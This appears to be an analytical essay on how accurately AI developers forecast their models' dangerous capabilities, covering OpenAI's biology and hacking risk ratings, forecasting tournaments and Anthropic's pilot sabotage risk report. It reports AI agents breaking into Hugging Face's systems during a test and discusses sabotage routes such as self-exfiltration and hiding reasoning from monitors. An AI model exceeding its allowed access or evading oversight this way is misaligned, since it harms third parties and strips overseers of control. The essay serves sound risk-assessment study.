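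On 18 June 2025 OpenAI wrote, "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology". Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI expected this of "some of the successors" of its o3 model, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. OpenAI gave no date. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it classified as High in biology, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*.

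OpenAI had forecast that models would reach High, and a month later it decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as if it had. It wrote at the release that it was taking a precautionary approach and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decision therefore doesn't show that the forecast was correct, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* later described the model as one that "did indeed rate 'high'".

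The forecast remained unconfirmed more than a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and wrote that further laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

OpenAI's wording also made its forecast more likely to come true than Anthropic's. Suppose each new model has a 25% chance of crossing a threshold that no earlier model has crossed. A forecast that the next model will cross it has a 25% chance of being right, but a forecast that at least one of the next six will do so has an 82% chance. A forecast with no limit on the number of models is almost certain to come true eventually.

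OpenAI may also have known a lot about ChatGPT Agent when it made the forecast, since it tests its most advanced models during training and the release was only 29 days away. If it had already seen worrying results, the June statement was closer to an early announcement than a forecast, like DeepMind's hints about StarCraft games it had already won. The warning could still be useful to people outside the company, who hadn't seen any such results.

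### The hacking forecast

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models "to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below that threshold, as was GPT-5.2-Codex, for which OpenAI repeated the sentence in December. OpenAI's best-known warning about hacking, also from December, was a statement of precaution rather than a forecast.

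On 23 January 2026, Sam Altman wrote, "We are going to reach the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework soon" (VOI, *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement*). GPT-5.3-Codex, released 13 days later on 5 February, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Altman announced that it "hits 'high'" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, stated that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

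The forecast was right about the timing of OpenAI's decision, but the trend OpenAI had publicized was a poor guide to how that decision would come about. Scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. Another rise of the same size would give an impossible 125% by February, while a more sensible S-shaped curve gives about 96%. But on the professional-level challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High.

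The other two tests must therefore have made the difference, since GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. On one, breaking into web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. The remaining test, in which models attacked simulated computer networks, was more realistic, but the networks had no defenders to notice and stop the attack.

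OpenAI considered passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High, so a model that passes them all may still be below the threshold.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model is certain to pass the company's tests for dangerous abilities, and a harmless one passes 40% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 52%. If the company's initial estimate had been 5%, a pass would raise the chance to only 12%. In both cases the company could truthfully say that it cannot rule out the danger.

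Preparing can be the right decision even when the chance of danger is 12%, because a false alarm usually costs much less than a miss. Suppose delaying a release and adding safeguards costs $20 million, and a dangerous model released without them would do $1 billion of damage. If the safeguards would prevent all of that damage, they are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. A company that faced a 10% chance of danger with each of ten models should add safeguards every time, even though it should expect nine of the models to be harmless. Counting those decisions as predictions of danger would make the company look like a poor forecaster.

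When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, one of its researchers stated this reasoning explicitly. The researcher couldn't "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to do severe biological harm but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

False alarms are also hard to identify afterwards. If nobody uses a model to make a weapon, the model may have been unable to help, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. The best evidence would come from controlled studies of how much the model helps people with harmless versions of the task. A company that has already added safeguards has less reason to pay for such studies, although showing that the model wasn't dangerous would let it remove restrictions that annoy customers.

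Those restrictions can be expensive. OpenAI delayed full access to GPT-5.3-Codex for software developers and limited its riskier uses to vetted security professionals. The expense gives a company a reason to rate its models as less dangerous than they are. But rating a model as dangerous also advertises how capable it is. It isn't clear which incentive is stronger, and the balance probably shifts as the required safeguards become more expensive.

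### Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The safety policy required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. A false alarm at this level would therefore be much more disruptive than one at High.

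OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and on tests from "the past few days". OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

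There seems to have been no dated public warning before this that a model might soon reach Critical. The previous winter's forecasts went only as far as High, and the August announcement cited the June 2025 biology warning as a precedent, not any earlier warning about Critical hacking ability. OpenAI deserves credit for telling the public within a day of reaching its conclusion, but that doesn't show it predicted the result.

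OpenAI published its final assessment 25 days later, on 1 September, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It had much better support for this conclusion than for the earlier High ratings because it had watched the model do something close to what the threshold describes. In tests on real software, experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a web browser and use them to break out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the defences in the public one, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

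Some of the other evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

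Irregular, an outside security company, tested whether models could find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. A strict reader could argue that one browser, one operating system and Irregular's results don't amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although it came with stricter obligations.

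OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release after the August warning, so the warning had consequences. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI classified Astra as Critical when the evidence was complete or when the safeguards were ready.

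OpenAI would have had trouble forecasting that a model would reach Critical from the tests it had used for High. By September it had retired both the hacking challenges and the web application test because models' scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. Newer tests showed a big jump between models. On one, which involves breaking out of software meant to contain a program, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. The first result alone would have given a forecaster little reason to expect the second.

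The table compares the four cases.

| Threshold | Earliest statement | First model treated as reaching it | Time between them | Did the company establish the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards | February 2025, "substantial probability" for the next model | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 months | No, it could not rule it out |
| OpenAI, High in biology | 18 June 2025, expected of "upcoming" models | ChatGPT Agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 days | No, and Astra's rating was still a precaution in September 2026 |
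| OpenAI, High in hacking | November 2025, expected "in the near future" | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Not for that model, but Astra later went further |
| OpenAI, Critical in hacking | 7 August 2026, "cannot rule out" for Astra | Astra, 1 September 2026 | 25 days | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |

All four intervals are three months or less, so even the forecasts that look successful are weak evidence of how well these companies can predict a year ahead. The Astra statement is the least like a forecast because it concerned a model that OpenAI was already testing.

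### Forecasts that a model will stay below a threshold

All of these statements warned that a dangerous ability was near. If a company publishes only warnings, readers can identify its false alarms but not any cases where it wrongly expected a model to be safe. Forecasts of safety would matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on a company's claim that a model can't do serious harm.

Companies publish findings that an existing model is below a threshold. For example, OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement, partly because it fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's research, which was below the warning score. Such a finding describes a model the company has already tested, but it includes an implicit forecast that nobody will get much more out of the model later. OpenAI cautions that its tests give only a lower bound, because better instructions, extra training or longer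 runs could bring out abilities the testers missed.

The clearest sign that these forecasts can go wrong came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly suggested that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face ‘is indicative of*). In August, Brockman said in *The Defender’s Window* that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

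Brockman's admission shows that OpenAI's errors aren't all on the side of caution, though its precautionary ratings might suggest that they are. He didn't say that OpenAI had given any model the wrong rating, and a model can belong at High and still do things that its makers didn't expect.

The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to other teams. It noted that the timing didn't prove the move was connected to the underestimate. But the change makes it harder to judge future assessments by past ones, since different people may be making the new ones.

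OpenAI already has some of the data it would need to forecast that a model will stay below a threshold. Astra scored below the warning level on all four of the company's current tests for Critical ability in biology. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30. Two more gains of that size would bring a model to the warning score of 0.60. On a test of predicting which altered viruses will assemble properly, which has a warning score of 0.600, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529.

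OpenAI could use results like these to publish a probability that its next major model will reach none of the four warning scores. For the forecast to be judged fairly, OpenAI would have to keep the tests and warning scores fixed until it had the result. It currently calls the warning scores preliminary and expects to change them.

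## Developers' forecasts compared with those of outsiders

Developers have rarely given probabilities when forecasting their own systems' performance, so we can usually tell only whether they were roughly right and in which direction they erred. The table covers the main dated statements about games, language models, public promises and dangerous abilities, with some outsiders' forecasts for comparison. It excludes recollections and refusals to predict.

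| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score, or direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1990 | Deep Thought team (developer) | Victory over the world champion, "perhaps as soon as 1992" | Won in 1997 | Not scorable; too early |
| February 1996 | Chung-Jen Tan, IBM (developer) | "A very good chance of winning" | Deep Blue lost 4–2 | Not scorable; too optimistic |
| January 1997 | Chung-Jen Tan, IBM (developer) | "Very high confidence that we will do very well" | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ | Not scorable; right |
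| 1997 | Most chess experts | At least 4 points out of 6 for Kasparov | He scored 2½ | Not scorable; underrated the machine |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom (developer of another Go program) | "Maybe ten years" until a program beats the best players | Under two years | Not scorable; too late |
| 2015 | Tuomas Sandholm (developer) | 50% for Claudico | Lost | 0.25 |
| February 2016 | DeepMind (developer) | "Confident" of beating Lee Sedol | AlphaGo won 4–1 | Not scorable; right |
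| February 2016 | Go players, as Hassabis reported them | Less than 5% for AlphaGo | Won | At least 0.90 |
| February 2016 | Good Judgment's public forecasters | Slightly over 50% for AlphaGo | Won | Just under 0.25 |
| February 2016 | Lee Sedol (opponent) | 5–0 or 4–1 to Lee | Lost 4–1 | Not scorable; underrated the program |
| January 2017 | Betting sites | 17–20% for Libratus | Won | 0.64–0.69 |
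| August 2018 | OpenAI Five (the program itself) | 95%, 76.2% and 2.9% in three games | Won, won, lost | 0.02 on average |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla (developer) | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | Not scorable; too early |
| Published 2023 | OpenAI (developer) | GPT-4's loss and coding results | Close, by OpenAI's account | Not scorable; too high for the easiest problems |
| February 2023 | An outsider | 79.4% for GPT-4 on MMLU | 86.4% | Not scorable; too low |
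| February 2025 | Anthropic (developer) | "Substantial probability" that the next model may need ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic added them | Not scorable; right |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic (developer) | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Not by then, except on some teams | Not scorable; too early |
| June 2025 | OpenAI (developer) | "Upcoming" models High in biology | Rated High a month later, as a precaution | Not scorable; unconfirmed |
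| October 2025 | OpenAI (developer) | Research intern by September 2026 | Met, on OpenAI's definition | Not scorable; a goal |
| Spring 2026 | Marin (developer) | Loss of 2.252 | Within 1% | Not scorable; close |

Sandholm's 50% is the only probability in the table that came from a human developer. OpenAI Five's estimates score far better, but the program produced them itself, and one of the three games was deliberately lopsided.

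These cases are too few to show whether developers are calibrated. If a developer's 70% forecasts came true only half the time, an outsider would need about 35 independent forecasts at that level to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem, with a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a calibrated developer. The table contains no 70% forecasts.

The statements without probabilities suggest that developers were usually right about systems they had already built, though Tan was wrong in 1996. When they still had to build the system, they often expected it too soon. Outsiders underrated the program in every row except Good Judgment's, but the table probably exaggerates their pessimism because people remember the matches that machines unexpectedly won. Even if a bookmaker's odds correctly imply a 17–20% chance for the program, it should win about one in every five or six matches.

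### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments avoid that problem because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows which results will be surprising. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

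Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Among the tests, MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY consists of questions about long texts.

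| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Brier scores would be misleading here because the cut-offs depend on the results. For a test score, each figure is most naturally read as the chance of a result at least as high as the real one. A calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many unrelated questions, since results should beat the forecaster's median about half the time. Both groups' averages are far lower. But the four questions all depended on the same few years of progress in language models, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

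In both AI and climate technology, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Climate experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because experts tend to be optimistic about their own subjects and AI happened to advance quickly.

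Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than those of a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not clearly beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions suited such algorithms because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, a developer's forecast is evidence of special insight only if it beats both the trend line and other people's forecasts.

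Other studies found smaller or less consistent errors. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI researchers had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, and would have scored worse if they had multiplied or divided the time to every milestone by 1.5. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

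For several tests between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts he collected from superforecasters on the platform Hypermind with his own and the Metaculus crowd's. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Hypermind group underestimated progress most, while Steinhardt and the crowd were the best calibrated. Knowledge of machine learning may have helped Steinhardt, but one person's forecasts can't establish that.

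The best evidence on calibration comes from a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025. Most said they had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
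| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

For each question, between 111 and 149 people also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across these six questions and one about public concern over technology, about 77% of the ranges contained the answer, close to the 80% expected from a calibrated group. The share varied from 87% for the software test to 58% for revenue. Seven related questions about a single year are a small sample, but no comparable data exist for a company forecasting its own models.

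These forecasters probably did better than the tournament's participants partly because they were forecasting about one year ahead instead of three. They also had more experience with AI and expected faster progress, but those among them who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than the rest.

### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its questions concern future dates, but actual progress has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

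One question was about the "80% time horizon" calculated by METR, an independent evaluator. An AI model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. Another question was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The other two rows come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel.

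| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Probably level in July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

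When the survey on time horizons opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected it to slightly more than double by the end of the year. Eighteen days later, METR published a result more than twice that record. The survey was still open, so the panel's medians may include forecasts from a few people who had seen the new result.

Superforecasters usually expect slower progress than experts do, but they expected faster progress on ForecastBench. They may have understood the test better. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many who predicted an early win for AI also thought it would mean little. The superforecasters' baseline dates from 2024, AI systems answer different questions, and many of those questions depend more on access to data than on judgement. The organizers also test many systems, so one could pass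 by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one passing would be 64%.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to play down an AI victory, but these objections are sound. Luck became a weaker explanation when more systems overtook the baseline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary table of data questions, up from one shortly before. One AI system also led on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

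Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it on some questions. In 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by the end of 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would give that forecast a score of 0.86. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off, with a median forecast of about 2054 for solving a problem of that kind.

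The forecaster blames two mistakes for his inaccurate forecasts. He had placed them halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it is roughly as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, small gains can be early signs of much larger ones.

### Forecasts by staff of AI companies

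No published study appears to score forecasts by staff of the leading AI companies separately from those of other experts. The persuasion tournament's results group all its AI experts together. LEAP began with 76 panellists from the AI industry, but only 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The panel's early surveys compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The industry group therefore seems to have expected much the same future as the others. The comparisons don't show whether the 20 people at leading companies differed from other industry panellists, or whose forecasts were more accurate.

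Company leaders' forecasts do differ from the panel's. Todd concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026 the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. He suggests that treating the leaders' six-month forecasts as six to 18 months would have worked well. Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic roughly fits this rule, but the robotaxis Musk promised in 2019 came much later.

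The comparison also favours executives because they choose what to predict and can hedge with "may" or "plausible", while panellists have to answer the questions they receive. For a fair comparison, executives would have to answer LEAP's questions with probabilities, preferably before seeing anyone else's answers.

### The value of inside knowledge

Outsiders' errors before matches probably came from a lack of information rather than a lack of motivation. The Go professionals judged AlphaGo by games it had played five months earlier, and the chess experts of 1997 knew little about how Deep Blue had changed. The people betting on Libratus had a strong financial reason to be accurate, yet they gave it at most a one-in-five chance of winning.

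While people were still submitting forecasts to the 2025 survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. Different people may have answered before and after, but the announcement is the obvious explanation for the change. OpenAI employees who knew o3's score in advance would have had a large advantage over the early forecasters, and publishing the score removed most of it.

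The advantage of seeing results early should shrink as forecasts look further ahead. A company that sees results six months before the public already knows the answer to a question about the next three months, but it has seen only a tenth of the period covered by a five-year forecast. This may partly explain why LEAP's industry group and its other experts gave similar long-range forecasts, while developers who had just tested a game program knew much more than its opponents.

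Experts without access to unreleased models can still underestimate AI progress. On 14 January, a METR researcher who considered METR's tests among the best in the field made forecasts for the year. About a month later, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the forecasts about software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

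Developers' inside knowledge also has limits, because they know more about their system than about the conditions in which people will use it, and forecasting requires knowledge of both. Before the 1996 match, IBM knew how Deep Blue worked but had little evidence of how it would do against Kasparov. OpenAI had tested its models extensively but, according to Brockman, still underestimated their real-world hacking abilities.

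### Incentives

Knowing more makes a forecast more accurate only if the forecaster reports what they believe. A developer whose system is about to play a match may prefer to sound modest, since low expectations make a win more impressive and a loss less embarrassing. OpenAI may have had this motive when it refused to predict the result of its match against OG, since its program had won a series of private matches. But IBM and DeepMind both expressed confidence before their matches, so developers don't always sound modest.

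Developers have a reason to sound optimistic to investors, who put money into companies they expect to grow. Musk made the robotaxi promise at an investor event. In documents about risk, companies have a reason to be cautious, because missing a danger could have serious consequences. The same developer could therefore sound too bold to investors and too cautious in a safety document without changing its beliefs.

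Outsiders can't easily correct for such incentives because they may get the direction wrong. Some respondents to the 2025 survey thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, in case the scores suggested their models were dangerous. Epoch AI considers this belief one of two main reasons the median forecast was 20 points too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025:

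| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts create biological threats and, to a lesser extent, overestimated OpenAI's incentive to play down the danger. But OpenAI raised that rating as a precaution, so the result shows that respondents misjudged how OpenAI would rate its models, and is weaker evidence that they misjudged the danger. The fourth row shows that a developer can also leave a forecast unresolved by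 changing its policy.

Outsiders also have incentives that can bias their predictions. Lee Sedol was about to play AlphaGo himself, and champions may avoid predicting defeat because it could give a human opponent a psychological advantage. Doug Polk, who doubted that Libratus had improved enough to win, had helped beat its predecessor. Forecasting tournaments reduce these pressures by rewarding accuracy, so errors in their forecasts are more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge than errors in remarks made before a match.

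### The planning fallacy

Developers may miss their dates for reasons other than salesmanship, since people with nothing to sell also expect to finish tasks sooner than they do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy. It persists even when people know that similar tasks have usually run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted only 49 days.

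Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. Forecasters tended to imagine the steps of their plan and pay little attention to how earlier projects had gone. When they did remember past delays, they blamed unusual circumstances.

Dividing the time a project took by the time forecast shows how far it overran. A ratio of 1 means it finished on time.

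| Forecast | Time forecast | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' theses | 34 days | 55 days | 1.6 |
| Deep Thought team, beating the champion | About 2 years | 6.6 years | About 3 |
| Musk, a million robotaxis | 20 months | Over 74 months | Over 3.7 |
| Amodei, 90% of merged code at Anthropic | 4.5 months (midpoint) | 9–15 months, on Redwood Research's estimate | 2–3.3 |
| OpenAI, research intern | 11 months | 10 months, on OpenAI's definition | 0.9 |
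| Coulom, beating the best Go players | 10 years | Under 2 years | Under 0.2 |

The projects with the largest overruns depended on hardware or on real roads. OpenAI met its goal on time, but it could influence both the work and how the goal was defined. Coulom, the only one forecasting progress that would come mainly from other teams, was also the only one who was much too pessimistic. This fits the finding about other people's tasks, though with only one forecast it could easily be a coincidence.

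The planning fallacy explains missed dates better than it explains forecasts about finished systems. By the eve of a match, the developers have built the program and are uncertain only about its strength and its opponent. They can judge these sensibly and still be badly wrong about when they will finish the next version. In 1995, for example, the Deep Blue team estimated fairly accurately the speed it needed to match Kasparov, but was far too optimistic about how soon it could build a machine of the planned size.

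Incentives and the planning fallacy can also reinforce each other. In later research, Buehler and colleagues found that people expecting a tax refund, who had a reason to file early, were more overoptimistic about when they would file than people who weren't expecting one. An executive who wants a product to arrive soon may therefore sincerely believe an unrealistic date. To tell sincere optimism from salesmanship, an outsider would need to see the forecasts executives give their own staff. If executives give staff and investors the same date, the planning fallacy is the more likely explanation.

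Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to start from how long similar projects had taken and only then consider what was special about the new one. A company whose past projects took twice as long as forecast would turn a one-year plan into a two-year forecast. This adjustment would have improved the dates for Deep Blue and the robotaxis, but it would have made OpenAI's forecast for the research intern about a year too late. A company can learn how much to adjust only by recording all its forecasts, including those for projects it later abandoned.

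## What the record means for safety cases

A company that underestimates a model's abilities may run something dangerous without enough protection. AI companies increasingly use safety cases to justify running their models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its writers start from a conclusion, such as "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe when our staff use it", break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each one.

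In October 2025, Anthropic published an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it described as practice for obligations it might face later. The report assessed the risk of "sabotage" by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions that the model took by itself and that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it thought nobody understood the possible routes to disaster well enough to agree on one.

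### Inside the pilot report

Anthropic rested most of its case on three claims:

| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| It is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work | Test results, experience of using it, similarity to earlier models |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Three tests of secretive behaviour, similarity to earlier models |
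| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable from one conversation to the next | An audit that looked for signs of harmful aims, monitoring of its use |

The claims in the first two rows make up the inability argument, the part of a safety case meant to show that the system isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Anthropic then went through nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or leaking company secrets. For each one, it listed the factors that reduced the risk and rated them weak, moderate or strong.

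Many of those factors depended on the inability argument. For the route in which the model copies itself to an outside computer and keeps running there, the only factor Anthropic rated strong was the high chance of detection. Anthropic expected a model with limited abilities to fail visibly and reveal the attempt in its written reasoning. It also relied on those limits to argue that its fairly simple tests of the model's goals were good enough.

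Underestimating a model's abilities can weaken several parts of a safety case at once, because a model with unexpected abilities would probably also be harder to test and monitor. Suppose a safety case fails only if the model is more capable than its developer believes (a 5% chance), has dangerous goals that the tests missed (10%) and escapes detection (10%). If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.05%. But if the second and third chances rise to 30% and 50% when the model is more capable than believed, the overall chance is 0.75%, or 15 times as high.

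### Where a forecast enters

The inability argument includes a forecast of how much people will get out of the model in use. Anthropic admitted that it wasn't highly confident that its tests of secretive behaviour had brought out everything Opus 4 could do. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR raised a similar doubt about the case's first claim. It thought Opus 4 might become reliable at hour-long software tasks if someone used enough computing on each attempt. METR didn't think this undermined the conclusion, because the method would be impractically expensive and because a model would need far more ability than that to be a sabotage risk, which gave the argument a wide margin for error.

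A company also needs a margin to cover the progress its models make between tests. In a hypothetical test of a dangerous skill, a score of 20% calls for stronger safeguards. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), each tenfold increase in computing power adds 2 to z, and the company tests its models whenever computing power has grown fivefold. A fivefold increase adds 1.4 to z, which takes a model from 5.8% to 20%, so the company should act when a model scores about 6%. But if each tenfold increase really adds 3, the model that scored 5.8% will reach 33% by the next test, so the company needs an accurate forecast of the rate of progress to set the right warning score.

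A safety margin lasts for less time when AI progress speeds up. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At double the speed, a company that tests its models every three months needs a margin that would have lasted six months before.

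The third place for a forecast is the claim that a case written for one model also covers the next. Anthropic listed the assumptions behind this claim and gave examples of events that would put them in doubt. Four of them concern forecasting:

| Assumption | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | At least five times as much reinforcement learning, or pretraining gains worth a fivefold increase in computing power |
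| The tests of the model's goals still work | Better reasoning, equal to at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025 |
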